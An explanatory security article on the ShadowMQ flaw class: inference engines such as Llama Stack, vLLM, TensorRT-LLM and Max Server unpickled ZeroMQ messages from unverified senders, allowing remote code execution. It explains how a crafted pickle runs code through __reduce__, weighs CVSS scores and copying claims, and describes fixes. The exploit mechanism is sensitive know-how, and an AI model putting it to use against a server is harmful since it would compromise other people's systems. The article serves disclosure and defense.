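# Unsafe pickle deserialization over ZeroMQ in LLM inference engines: Llama Stack and ShadowMQ

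## How a ZeroMQ message could run code on a Llama Stack server

In November 2025, Oligo Security gave the name ShadowMQ to a flaw shared by several programs for serving large language models. These programs split their work among processes that exchanged messages over ZeroMQ, a library that connects processes on one machine or across a network. They decoded the messages with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickle data can include instructions to call functions, so anyone who could get a message to one of the ZeroMQ sockets could run their own commands on the server, which is called remote code execution (RCE).

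The first case was Llama Stack, an open-source framework that Meta introduced in July 2024 for building applications on its Llama models. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* describes the flaw and is named after its CVE number, a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability. Meta's fix shows the old and new code side by side, which makes Llama Stack a good case for learning the mechanism.

### Processes, sockets and addresses

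An inference engine is software that loads a trained model and answers requests with it. A small model can run in one process on one GPU, but the largest models may not fit on a single machine. Red Hat's *distributed inference with vllm* (2025) gives DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 405B as examples. For such models, the engine puts successive layers on different machines and sends the intermediate results from one to the next. Splitting the weights across several GPUs can also make a model faster, because the GPUs can read their memory in parallel.

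vLLM's *Shared Memory IPC Caching* (2025), a post from the project behind a popular open-source inference engine, describes the usual division of labor. A front-end process receives and prepares user requests, a coordinator schedules them, and workers run the model, one per GPU. Each stage usually has its own process so that the stages can scale and run independently. Processes do not share variables, so any data passed between them has to be sent as bytes. The data can be large. According to vLLM, a single maximum-size image for one Cohere model is around 9 MB.

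Serialization turns objects into bytes, and deserialization turns the bytes back into objects. A process sends and receives these bytes through endpoints called sockets. In pyzmq, the Python version of ZeroMQ, one process calls `bind()` with an address to make its socket listen there. According to PyZMQ, sockets on the other side call `connect()` with the same address.

The bind address determines which computers can try to connect. A socket bound to 127.0.0.1 (localhost) accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A socket bound to `tcp://*` listens on all of the machine's network interfaces, which is why Oligo Security advises against it. Unless a firewall blocks the traffic, any computer that can reach the machine over the network can open a connection.

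A plain ZeroMQ socket does not authenticate its peers with a password or certificate, so any program that speaks the protocol and knows the port can connect just as the engine's own worker does. ZeroMQ has an optional security layer, CURVE, which encrypts the traffic and checks keys, but the developer has to turn it on. Many developers might not bother, because the socket carries internal traffic between two parts of one program and so seems private. Whether it is private can depend on one string in the source code, the address the socket binds to.

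### How pickle rebuilds an object

JSON, a common text format for data, carries text, numbers, lists and a few other plain values. Pickle can carry almost any Python object because a pickle is a small program. When Python loads a pickle, it follows instructions to store strings, group values, look up functions by module and name, and call them with given values. Pickle needs the call instruction because many objects can only be created by calling a constructor. The pickle therefore has to contain the constructor's name and arguments.

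A Python class can supply its own recipe through a method called `__reduce__`, which returns something to call and the arguments to call it with. Here is a harmless one:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return open, ("/tmp/hello.txt", "w")

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
pickle.loads(data)
```

The name `Greeting` doesn't appear in `data`. When `pickle.dumps()` serializes the object, it calls `__reduce__` and stores a reference to Python's `open` function, the two strings, and an instruction to call the function with them. `pickle.loads()` then makes that call, which creates an empty file at `/tmp/hello.txt` before the last line returns an open file instead of a greeting. If the data refers to a function that runs shell commands instead of `open`, the sender can do anything that the receiving process has permission to do.

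The `__reduce__` method runs on the sender's side. Oligo Security says that `pickle.loads()` looks for `__reduce__` on the incoming object, which is slightly imprecise, because the server never receives the attacker's class and doesn't need it. The server only needs the function that the stream refers to, and `open` comes with every Python installation. So developers cannot protect a server by checking that their own classes have no dangerous `__reduce__` methods.

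The timing is just as awkward for the defender. The call happens inside `pickle.loads()`, before the program has any object to inspect.

Lincoln Loop's *Playing with Pickle Security* quotes the warning in Python's own documentation: "Never unpickle data received from an untrusted or unauthenticated source." The post questions how many programmers check the documentation each time they use the module, and notes that pickle is easy to mistake for just another serialization format. The mistake is even easier to make with pyzmq's `recv_pyobj()`, which receives a message and immediately unpickles it, because the word "pickle" doesn't appear in the line of code that calls it. PyZMQ describes the method as a very basic wrapper around `pickle.loads(recv())`.

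### From the socket to the command

Applications connect to Llama Stack through its main API. Oligo Security noticed that Llama Stack also ran a second TCP server for traffic between its own processes. That server belonged to "Meta Reference", Llama Stack's default inference code.

The old code survives in the lines that Meta deleted, which are visible in Llama Stack's *JSON serialization for parallel processing queue*, the commit that fixed the flaw. At startup the main process launched the model in a separate group of processes, sent it the string "READY?" and waited for "YES READY". After that, every user request took the same route:

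1. The main process packed the conversation, the temperature, the maximum length and a few other settings into one Python object and sent it with `send_pyobj()`.
2. The first worker took the bytes off its socket and handed them straight to `pickle.loads()`.
3. If there were several workers, the first one passed the task on to the rest.
4. The worker sent its output back as pickles, and the main process read each one with `recv_pyobj()`, in a method called `run_inference`. This is the method that Oligo singled out.

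An attacker's message would have entered at the second step or the fourth. Both ends unpickled whatever arrived, so the attack would have worked whichever end was listening. The attacker did not have to time the message carefully, because the worker polled its socket for new tasks and, during generation, checked it again before sending each piece of output in case the user had cancelled.

The old code checked messages only after unpickling them. The worker compared each task with a marker for cancelled requests. The main process compared each reply with a marker for the end of the output, then tested whether it was an error. These checks needed an unpickled object, and pickle follows the message's instructions while building that object. A command in a malicious message would therefore have run even if the message had no prompt or settings and made no sense as an inference request.

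Pickle was convenient for this job because the worker could send back whatever it had, including the Python exception when something went wrong. For the JSON replacement, Meta had to define seven kinds of message by name.

An attack required three conditions: the attacker could reach the socket, the socket accepted messages without authenticating the sender, and the receiver decoded them with pickle. Removing any one of these prevents the attack or at least limits it. Binding the socket to a localhost address blocks other machines, but not other users or compromised programs on the same machine. Checking the sender's key blocks unauthorized senders, and if the message format cannot call functions, a malicious message is only a malformed request.

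The code settles the second and third conditions, but the first is less clear. Oligo Security describes the socket as one that anyone could write to, but it also limits the attack to "scenarios where the ZeroMQ socket is exposed over the network", and in its demonstration it looked for open sockets on the same host. Its write-up does not give the bind address, and Meta's fix did not change it. It is therefore unclear whether a default installation was open to the whole network or only to someone who already had access to the machine.

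This flaw put deployments at risk if they ran inference through Meta Reference, Llama Stack's default provider. Many deployments were never at risk, because Llama Stack lets operators choose another provider. Oligo Security lists those that used AWS Bedrock or Together AI as unaffected. The same should hold for a setup that appears in Llama Stack's commit log (2024) on 5 October, which used vLLM for inference and Meta Reference for everything else, although vLLM turned out to have a flaw of the same kind.

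### Report, fix and CVE

Oligo reported the flaw to Meta on 29 September 2024. Meta evaluated the report the next day and confirmed on 1 October that the relevant teams were working on a fix. According to Llama Stack's log, the developer Dalton Flanagan added a security policy file on 8 October and committed the fix on the afternoon of 9 October. Version 0.0.41, the first safe version, came out on 10 October, only eleven days after the report.

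The commit's title and message describe a change of message format and do not mention security. This is common practice and avoids alerting attackers before users have upgraded. But users who read the log had no particular reason to upgrade quickly until the CVE appeared almost two weeks later.

Meta reserved the CVE number on 21 October and published the entry on 23 October, according to the full record republished by GCVE (2024). Oligo Security gives the date as 24 October. The record received its first update that day, according to the change history at OpenCVE (2024), which may explain Oligo's date.

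### 6.3 or 9.8?

CVSS is a standard method for scoring the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The scorer answers a fixed set of questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw and what the attacker gains, and these answers, together called the "vector", determine the score. Oligo Security reports that Snyk, a company that keeps a vulnerability database, scored the Llama Stack flaw 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0, both critical, while Meta scored it 6.3, which is medium.

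The 6.3 score does not seem to come from Meta. Meta's part of the GCVE record has a description and a category ("Deserialization of Untrusted Data") but no score. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the 6.3 on 24 October as part of its work filling in CVE records.

CISA's eight-entry vector describes an attack that comes over the network (AV, for attack vector) and has low complexity (AC). The attacker needs low privileges (PR), such as an ordinary account, and no user has to click on anything (UI, for user interaction). The damage stays within the vulnerable component, and the harms to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) are all low.

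Version 3.1 turns these answers into a score by arithmetic. When the damage stays within the component, the base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to the next tenth:

- Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where a low rating counts as 0.22 and a high one as 0.56.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI, where low privileges count as 0.62 and no privileges as 0.85.

CISA's answers give an impact of 3.37 and an exploitability of 2.84. The sum is 6.21, which rounds up to 6.3. If the attacker needs no privileges and all three harms are high, the parts become 5.87 and 3.89, and the total is 9.8. That is the ceiling for a flaw whose damage stays within the component, and no other set of answers reaches it. Changing the answers one at a time shows where the gap comes from:

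| Attack from | Privileges needed | Harm (all three) | Version 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Low | Low | 6.3 (CISA) |
| Network | None | Low | 7.3 |
| Network | Low | High | 8.8 |
| Network | None | High | 9.8 (Snyk) |
| Same machine | Low | High | 7.8 |

Most of the difference between the CVSS scores comes from the ratings of harm, and very little comes from the choice of CVSS version. Mend.io's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024) applies assumptions like CISA's under version 4.0 and gets 5.3. Under the same version, an attack that needs no privileges and does high harm to the vulnerable system alone scores 9.3.

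Snyk has a much better case on harm. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting llama-stack package* (2024) points out that an attacker can execute arbitrary code, and anyone who can do that inside the inference process can read the prompts, alter the answers or shut the model down. CISA seems to agree elsewhere. On the same afternoon, it added a second assessment to the record, using a scheme meant to help organizations decide how urgently to patch, and rated the technical impact "total", which is hard to reconcile with three ratings of "low".

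Whether the attacker needed privileges is harder to judge because the bind address is missing. The socket had no login, so an attacker who could reach it over the network needed no account. If it listened only on localhost, the attacker needed some way onto the machine, but the attack would then count as local, and the score would be the 7.8 in the last row. So 9.8 looks right for an exposed socket and 7.8 for a local one, while 6.3 is hard to justify on any reading.

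The US National Vulnerability Database had not yet published its own score when Oligo wrote, because its analysis was still pending. By June 2026, GCVE listed the status as "Deferred". As of 24 October 2024, CISA knew of no exploitation. The GCVE record also includes a statistical forecast from the end of October 2026, which estimates a chance of about 0.9% that the vulnerability will be exploited within the next 30 days.

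### The library's share of the blame

Oligo also raised the problem with pyzmq. Its maintainer, minrk on GitHub, agreed that the usage was unsafe. In the reply Oligo quotes, minrk wrote that `recv_pyobj()`, like pickle, is only for trusted sources, that pyzmq does not itself run it on an open socket, and that it "sounds like meta-llama made an unsafe choice".

This is a fair description of who did what, since the library offers the method and the application decides where to listen and whether to authenticate. But the library's documentation had not made the danger easy to see. PyZMQ's earlier serialization guide warned only that the built-in methods were meant for convenience, not performance. Its example compressed pickles, sent them over a socket and unpickled them at the other end without checking the sender, and the guide did not mention code execution. A developer who followed it would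 have done roughly what Llama Stack did.

The maintainer evidently saw this too. In the commit message for *warn about and de-emphasize send/recv_pyobj*, dated 15 October, minrk (2024) acknowledged that some "ancient examples" used the method, "which gives the impression it's a good idea". The change replaced pickle with JSON in one of those examples and added warnings to the guides and method descriptions. One warning became more explicit before PyZMQ merged the change on 22 October. The draft said that unpickling "includes arbitrary code execution"; the final text says that the message's sender can execute code on the receiver's machine.

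PyZMQ's current guide describes calling `recv_pyobj()` as "explicitly trusting incoming messages with full arbitrary code execution". It suggests two kinds of protection. One is to block messages from untrusted senders, using CURVE or, for local sockets, file permissions. The other is to sign each message with an HMAC, a tag computed from the message and a secret key, and to verify the tag before unpickling, because malicious code in the message can run during unpickling.

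The guide's new example of signed pickles follows that order, but it does not run as printed. It misspells `hashlib`, uses an undefined variable, and defines its signing function with a parameter that the calls omit. These mistakes make the code crash, which is better than skipping the check, but a hurried developer may use the old one-line method instead. The library's own example file, which Debian copies as *serialsocket.py*, also signs its pickles and imports the right module.

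PyZMQ 26.2.1 added warnings about `recv_pyobj()` but did not change how the method works. The release notes describe it as discouraged but not deprecated. Oligo Security writes that pyzmq "issued a fix", but programs that already called the method continued to unpickle whatever reached their sockets.

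## The same flaw in other inference engines, and the evidence that it was copied

After the Llama Stack case, researchers at Oligo Security looked for the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in other inference engines. In November 2025, the company reported finding it in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve, and wrote that the major engines had "nearly identical unsafe patterns".

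Oligo also said that the flaw spread because developers copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The name ShadowMQ refers to both the flaw and its spread through copying.

Public CVE records confirm the flaw in vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, although an attacker would gain access quite differently in each. The evidence that the flaw was copied is much weaker.

### vLLM: machines that trusted their primary host

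For a large model, vLLM can use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's weights across several GPUs. All the GPUs work on the same request at once, so one process has to send the same instructions to all the others. vLLM does this with a component called `MessageQueue`, which vLLM's documentation describes as having one writer. Processes on a single machine can share memory, but vLLM's older V0 engine used ZeroMQ when the GPUs were on several machines.

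According to GCVE's *GHSA-9PCC-GVX5-R5WM* (2025), a copy of the vLLM maintainers' advisory for CVE-2025-30165, the primary host opened a publishing socket. Each secondary host connected to it, subscribed, and unpickled whatever the primary sent.

To attack the secondary hosts here, an attacker had to control the primary host or impersonate it. Sending a malicious pickle to a listening socket would not have worked, because an attacker who connected to the primary would have been another subscriber, and subscribers do not publish messages to each other.

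The maintainers describe both routes, each of which required the attacker to have a foothold first. An attacker who had already broken into the primary could publish a malicious pickle and take over every other host in the deployment. An attacker without that access could try ARP cache poisoning, which feeds false address information to machines on a local network so that they send their traffic to the attacker's computer.

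It also affected few deployments. Only those running tensor parallelism across several hosts on the V0 engine were vulnerable. The maintainers did not expect multi-host tensor parallelism to be common, and V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.0, for an attacker on an adjacent network with low privileges. That score is "high" on the CVSS scale, where "critical" starts at 9.0, although Oligo Security calls the flaw critical.

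Someone else reported the flaw in this code before Oligo did. GitLab's *CVE-2024-11041* (2025) describes how the queue's `dequeue()` method, in the same file, passed data from a socket straight to `pickle.loads()`. The report came through huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, according to GCVE (2025). It became public on 20 March 2025, almost seven weeks before Oligo's CVE.

The earlier record's score of 9.8 is based on the assumption that anyone on the network could attack without an account. That looks too high, because the vulnerable hosts connected out to a known machine.

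### Twice in the Mooncake connector

vLLM had pickles crossing the network in another place too. While reading a prompt, an engine builds up intermediate results called the KV cache, which it needs in order to generate the answer. Some operators use separate machines for reading prompts and generating answers, so the cache has to travel between them. vLLM could hand this job to a system called Mooncake. Only deployments that used the Mooncake integration had the two flaws that followed.

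vLLM disclosed the first, CVE-2025-29783, on 19 March 2025. According to OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025), the function that received cache data, `recv_tensor()`, passed raw bytes from the network to `pickle.loads()`. Version 0.8.0 fixed it.

The advisory originally stated that the sockets listened on all of the host's network interfaces. A later edit struck out that sentence and explained that the pickled data arrived through a socket that connected to one host, named in a configuration file. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2025-29783 Detail* (2025), still has the original wording, which makes the flaw look more serious than the edited advisory does.

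The second flaw, CVE-2025-32444, followed 41 days later. *Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (russellb, 2025) reproduces the vulnerable line, in which the connector read an acknowledgement with `recv_pyobj()` and so unpickled it, although an acknowledgement needs to carry very little information. This time the vulnerable sockets listened on all interfaces, and OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

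Both flaws affected versions from 0.6.5 onward, so the second was already present when vLLM fixed the first. Operators who upgraded to 0.8.0 for safety still had the more dangerous of the two. A developer who searched the file for `pickle.loads` would have missed the call to `recv_pyobj()`. It is unknown whether anyone searched that way, but the case shows how easily the pattern can survive a fix, even when maintainers know about the danger and are looking at the right connector.

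### TensorRT-LLM and Max Server

NVIDIA's flaw, CVE-2025-23254, was in the Python executor of TensorRT-LLM, in the sockets used for communication between processes (UAE Cyber Security Council, 2025). GCVE (2025) lists every version before 0.18.2 as affected, on Windows, Linux and macOS, and mentions no setting that had to be enabled. But according to NVIDIA, an attack requires "local access to the TRTLLM server", so the attacker needed an account on the machine or control of a program running there.

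NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.8, a point higher than the 7.8 for a local attack on Llama Stack, because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component.

Oligo Security seems to be mistaken in writing that NVD rated the same flaw critical, at 9.3. The NVD data in GCVE's record contains only NVIDIA's score of 8.8 and the status "Awaiting Analysis". According to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025), which shows no 9.3 either, the status had become "Deferred" by April 2026. The number could have come from another database or another flaw. Snyk gave the Llama Stack flaw 9.3 under CVSS version 4.0, and the CVSS values NVIDIA chose would also produce 9.3 if the attacker needed no privileges.

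According to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* (2025), Modular's flaw, CVE-2025-60455, affects only versions before 25.6 run with `--experimental-enable-kvcache-agent` turned on. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-60455* explains that this agent unpickled ZeroMQ messages from anyone who could deliver them.

Published severity scores disagree about whether the attacker must be on the same machine. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-60455* lists a score of 8.4 for a local attack, while OSV's *GHSA-7xcv-9j6c-2fmc* (2025) lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3 for an attack over the network. Llama Stack's scores disagreed in the same way. In both cases, where an attack could come from depends on the address where the socket listened.

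Every flaw in the table below has the highest rating for harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The version 3 scores differ only because of how the attacker gets in and how far the damage can spread.

| Flaw | Attack from | Privileges needed | Damage spreads beyond component | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM queue (CVE-2025-30165) | Adjacent network | Low | No | 8.0 |
| vLLM queue, earlier record (CVE-2024-11041) | Network | None | No | 9.8 |
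| Mooncake cache data (CVE-2025-29783) | Adjacent network | Low | Yes | 9.0 |
| Mooncake acknowledgement (CVE-2025-32444) | Network | None | Yes | 10.0 |
| TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | Same machine | Low | Yes | 8.8 |
| Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) | Same machine | None | No | 8.4 |

The unsafe step, unpickling a message from an unverified sender, is "nearly identical" across the engines, but the risk to an operator differs.

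### Who copied from whom?

The best evidence of copying is in SGLang. According to Oligo Security, SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM" and has the same deserialization logic as CVE-2025-30165. Developers add such headers to credit the source of their code, so the file was very likely adapted from vLLM.

Copying from vLLM does not explain all of SGLang's messaging code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates SGLang's repository to January 2024, and vLLM did not merge the first version of its queue until that June, so SGLang's earlier messaging code can't have come from that queue.

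Oligo says that Modular's Max Server "borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang", but it doesn't quote a header, a commit or any matching lines. The claim may well be right, since Oligo's researchers had studied all three programs. But vLLM's vulnerable queue sent instructions to GPU workers, while Modular's vulnerable agent dealt with the KV cache.

Oligo offers no specific link for TensorRT-LLM or Sarathi-Serve.

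Oligo used "root cause" for the unsafe use of ZeroMQ and pickle, and it began its account with Llama Stack because its researchers first noticed the problem there. Some press coverage puts Llama Stack at the start of the chain. The Hacker News wrote that "the root cause is a vulnerability in Meta's" framework, which Oligo did not say. The order in which Oligo found the flaws doesn't show the order in which developers wrote them.

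The dates make Meta's code an unlikely origin. A vLLM developer proposed the shared-memory queue in youkaichao (2024), in *[Core][Distributed] add shm broadcast*, and the project merged it on 21 June 2024, about a month before Meta introduced Llama Stack. The proposal does not mention ZeroMQ, and vLLM's advisory lists 0.5.2 as the first affected version, so the network part may have come slightly later. The dates are too close to establish which project unpickled a ZeroMQ message first, but the queue itself cannot have come from a public release of Llama Stack.

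The code is better evidence than the dates on whether the flaw was copied. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ for requests and replies between two processes, while vLLM's queue was a one-way broadcast to many readers. Llama Stack also needed to broadcast tasks to its workers, but the old code shown in Llama Stack's fix did this with a PyTorch function instead of ZeroMQ. The two projects combined ZeroMQ and pickle for different purposes and structured the code differently.

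There is also no sign that Meta copied from vLLM. The file carries Meta's license notice and doesn't credit another engine. Meta's developers also had their own reason to write it. An early version of Llama Stack wraps Meta's own Llama code, and a comment explains that the developers wanted to run a model in parallel without the usual command-line launcher, including from a notebook.

Independent use of the same library explains this case better. An engine written in Python has to move Python objects between processes, and PyZMQ lists `recv_pyobj()` as an ordinary socket method, alongside `recv_json()` and `recv_string()`. PyZMQ's examples promoted the method until October 2024. Two developers who had never seen each other's code could easily have chosen it, or have called `pickle.loads()` themselves, as vLLM's developers did.

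Other engines made similar choices, though these examples are only suggestive. LightLLM also connects its processes through ZeroMQ, but its architecture guide doesn't mention pickle. Ecosyste.ms dates LightLLM's repository to July 2023, a year before Llama Stack appeared. UbiquitousLearning's documentation for another engine describes sending objects with pyzmq's pickle method as "simple but slow" for large data, but its developers may have borrowed their design from someone else.

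Copied code usually keeps some accidental features of the original, such as variable names, comments or an odd order of steps. Oligo could test its claim that the code was copied by publishing the vulnerable files from TensorRT-LLM and Max Server next to vLLM's. If the files shared only a call to pickle, that would suggest the projects used it independently.

### Thousands of open sockets

Oligo Security also reports finding "thousands of exposed ZMQ sockets" on the public internet, some of them "clearly belonging to production inference servers". It searched for the fixed bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection over TCP.

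Those bytes show that a program speaking ZeroMQ responds to connections from unknown clients. They arrive before any application message, so they don't show whether the program uses pickle or is even written in Python. Many of these sockets may have nothing to do with language models. Oligo doesn't say how many belonged to inference servers or how it recognized them.

The count is also a poor measure of exposure to some of the flaws. A scan finds listening sockets, but vLLM's vulnerable hosts made outgoing connections. A scan might find the primary host, but that host did not unpickle the broadcasts. If NVIDIA is right that its flaw needed local access, an internet scan would not find that one either. The Mooncake acknowledgement socket is the clearest example of a vulnerable socket that a scan could have found, because it listened on every interface.

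Oligo would have had trouble going further, because the direct way to learn whether a socket unpickles its input is to send it a pickle that does something observable, which means running code on a stranger's server. That is a good reason for the gap in the evidence, but the evidence is still incomplete. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* repeats the count right before a warning that one vulnerable call could compromise an entire AI operation, and a reader could easily conclude that Oligo had found thousands of vulnerable servers.

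Oligo gives a long list of organizations that use SGLang, including xAI, LinkedIn and Oracle Cloud, taken from SGLang's GitHub page. The list is evidence that the engine is popular, but not that any of these organizations left a vulnerable socket open.

### Why developers would copy it

Oligo says developers borrow components from each other because open-source AI projects compete on performance and move quickly, not because the developers are careless. In its account, a component that makes an engine faster may bring an unsafe message format with it. Oligo adds that documentation rarely warns about methods such as `recv_pyobj()`, and that code-generation tools like ChatGPT repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

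This is plausible, but Oligo offers little evidence for it beyond the SGLang header. It cites no interviews with the developers involved.

vLLM's queue does at least fit the part about performance. youkaichao justified the shared-memory version with a benchmark on eight H100 GPUs, in which throughput rose from 32.76 to 33.91 requests per second, a gain of 3.5%. Reviewers asked about blocking, processor load and the order of messages. These were sensible questions about a queue between processes on one machine, where a malicious sender is a much smaller worry than on a network.

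The complaint about documentation was out of date by November 2025, because PyZMQ had added its warnings a year earlier.

Oligo does not support the remark about code-generation tools with a prompt, an output or a vulnerable file that such a tool wrote. If the remark is right, it weakens the case for copying between projects, because developers who got the same common example from a chatbot would end up with the same unsafe line without opening each other's repositories.

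## How Meta, NVIDIA, Modular and vLLM removed or contained the flaw

An attacker could run code through one of these sockets only if they could reach it and the receiver accepted messages from anyone and decoded them with pickle. Meta and Modular stopped using pickle for the affected messages. NVIDIA kept pickle but made the receiver check the sender. vLLM's maintainers left the vulnerable code unchanged because a newer engine had already replaced it by default, and they advised anyone still using the old engine to secure their network.

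### Replacing pickle

Llama Stack 0.0.41 sends JSON and validates it with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against types the developer has declared. Modular moved Max Server's KV cache agent to msgpack, a compact binary format. Oligo Security dates Modular's patch to June 2025, but OSV's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability* (2025) lists versions 25.3 to 25.5 as affected and 25.6 as the first fixed release, so the version number is a safer guide for operators than the patch date.

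Neither format has pickle's instruction for calling a function, so a function's name in a message is only text. Pydantic builds Python objects from JSON, but the receiving program chooses the classes. If a developer declares the temperature as a number, Pydantic rejects a message with "hot" in that field. A shell command in the prompt field goes to the model as a prompt.

Replacing pickle makes extra work for developers, especially with tensors, the arrays of numbers that models compute with. PyTorch provides pickle with instructions for rebuilding a tensor. Without pickle, the sender has to supply the tensor's shape and number type along with its raw bytes. A 2 × 3 tensor of 16-bit numbers takes up 12 bytes, but the same 12 bytes could also represent a 3 × 2 tensor or three 32-bit numbers.

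JSON also has no type for raw bytes, which msgpack can carry directly. To put bytes in JSON, developers usually encode them as base64 text. This makes them a third larger, so the 9 MB image in vLLM's example would grow to about 12 MB.

vLLM's newer V1 engine can avoid putting tensors in the message at all. According to vLLM's documentation, the msgpack message holds a small descriptor, and the tensor travels through a PyTorch queue that shares memory between processes. The engine then has to match each descriptor to its tensor and clean up afterwards. PyTorch's queue still uses pickle internally, but it connects related processes on one machine and doesn't listen on the network.

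Custom Python objects need similar work, because each class needs rules for converting its objects to plain data and back. A data-only format can't carry code, such as a user-supplied function that adjusts the model's output. A developer in a hurry may get around this by putting a pickle inside the msgpack message, which brings the flaw back.

Changing the serialization format also doesn't restrict who can connect. Meta's fix left the bind address unchanged, so anyone who could already reach the socket could still try to use the GPU by sending a well-formed request. This is much less serious than remote code execution, but it is a reason to authenticate senders as well.

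### Checking the sender with an HMAC

NVIDIA's flaw was in the `ZeroMqQueue` class, according to Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting tensorrt-llm package* (2025). NVIDIA announced the update in its *Security Bulletin* (2025) on 29 April 2025. In its release notes, NVIDIA says only that version 0.18.2 "addresses known security issues", but Oligo Security reports that the company added HMAC validation.

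For a secret key K, a message m and a hash function H, such as SHA-256, the HMAC tag is:

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

Here K is the key padded to a fixed length, opad and ipad are public constants, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and ‖ joins two values end to end. A single SHA-256 hash of the key followed by the message would be weaker, because an attacker could append bytes to a message and compute the new tag without knowing the key.

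This short program does the same kind of check, though it is not NVIDIA's code:

```python
import hmac, os, pickle

key = os.urandom(32)

def pack(obj):
    message = pickle.dumps(obj)
    return message + hmac.digest(key, message, "sha256")

def unpack(packet):
    message, tag = packet[:-32], packet[-32:]
    expected = hmac.digest(key, message, "sha256")
    if not hmac.compare_digest(tag, expected):
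        raise ValueError("wrong tag")
    return pickle.loads(message)
```

Suppose the engine sends `pack({"prompt": "Hello"})`. The receiver separates the last 32 bytes from the rest, recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key, and gets the same 32 bytes. It then unpickles the message to recover the prompt.

If an attacker without the key sends the `Greeting` pickle from the Llama Stack example, followed by 32 zero bytes, the receiver computes a different tag and raises an error before it reaches `pickle.loads()`. Python therefore never calls `open` to create the file. The attacker's chance of guessing the right tag is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Altering a genuine message doesn't work either, because the old tag no longer matches.

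IPython's parallel computing tools, which also pass messages between processes, use HMACs in the same way to protect people who share a machine. By default, the key is a pseudo-random 128-bit number.

The name of TensorRT-LLM's `use_hmac_encryption` option is misleading. An HMAC does not encrypt messages, so anyone who can watch the traffic can still read the prompts and answers.

Anyone who has the key can still run code, because the receiver unpickles every message with a valid tag. NVIDIA's *Source code for tensorrt_llm.executor.utils* defines an environment variable for passing a key to a separate process. On Linux, a program can usually read the environment variables of other processes running under the same user account. A key stored there helps protect against other machines and ordinary users with other accounts, but gives little protection against a program already running under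 the engine's account.

The basic check doesn't stop replayed messages either. If an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again with its valid tag, the receiver will accept it. The attacker can't insert new code this way, but could make the engine repeat a request. Numbering the messages and rejecting old numbers would prevent this. Using a new key at each startup makes recordings from earlier runs useless.

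### TensorRT-LLM's other channels

The HMAC in TensorRT-LLM 0.18.2 did not cover every channel between its processes. In December 2025, the developer Superjomn (2025) added a key to the channel for remote procedure calls, through which one process calls functions in another. The program now generates this key, 32 random bytes, at startup and gives it to both sides. But the key is an optional argument. A channel created without one still works and sends unsigned messages, so a developer who forgets the key may not notice.

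In March 2026, yibinl-nvidia (2026), in *[TRTLLM-11176][fix] Security Issue Fix cherry pick* brought two similar fixes into the 1.2 release. One added an HMAC key to the ZeroMQ queue used with MPI, a standard way to run one program as many cooperating processes. The other limited what the engine unpickled when it received "weight handles", which give one process access to model weights held by another.

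On 20 May 2026, NVIDIA disclosed flaws in the MPI server (MITRE, *CVE-2025-33255*, 2026) and the handles (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-24142*, 2026). Both CVE records list versions before 1.2 as affected, but NVIDIA tells users in its *Security Bulletin* (2026) to install 1.2.1, which is the safer choice.

The scores for these two flaws also differ. NVIDIA gave them 7.5 and 6.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave both 9.8, according to Corgea, a security company. NVIDIA assumed, at least for the MPI flaw, that the attacker was already on the machine with high privileges, while the database's scores were based on an attacker on the network with no account. Corgea points out that on a shared GPU cluster, one customer's job may be able to send data to a part of the system that the developers considered internal. NVIDIA's assumption seems reasonable for a machine with one trusted user, but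 not for a shared cluster.

More flaws followed in July. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026) describes "unauthorized zeroMQ deserialization" in the visual generation server, in versions up to 1.3.0 rc11. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-47472* (2026) describes a flaw, in versions up to 1.3.0 rc16, in communication between processes that an attacker under the same user account could exploit. The record doesn't explain the mechanism, but a key in an environment variable offers little protection against such an attacker. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026) covers a flaw in the restricted unpickler for model weights.

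### Retiring vLLM's old engine

The vLLM maintainers wrote in their advisory for CVE-2025-30165, reproduced by GCVE, that a fix would be "fairly invasive" and that they "have decided not to fix this issue". Oligo Security, however, writes that vLLM fixed the flaw by replacing the V0 engine with a safe V1 default.

The two accounts describe the same events, but "not fixed" is the more accurate description of the position in May 2025. V1 became the default engine in version 0.8.0, before vLLM published the advisory that month. Anyone who installed that version or a later one and kept the default engine avoided the flaw, which is presumably what Oligo means by "fixed". But the vulnerable code remained, and operators who switched V0 back on and ran tensor parallelism across several machines were as exposed as before. vLLM only advised them to use a secure network.

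The decision was defensible, since few people were likely to use this setup and the project was already replacing V0. An HMAC might have been a smaller change than a new message format. It would have stopped an attacker from impersonating the primary host, but an attacker who had broken into the primary could have signed malicious messages with the key it used for its own.

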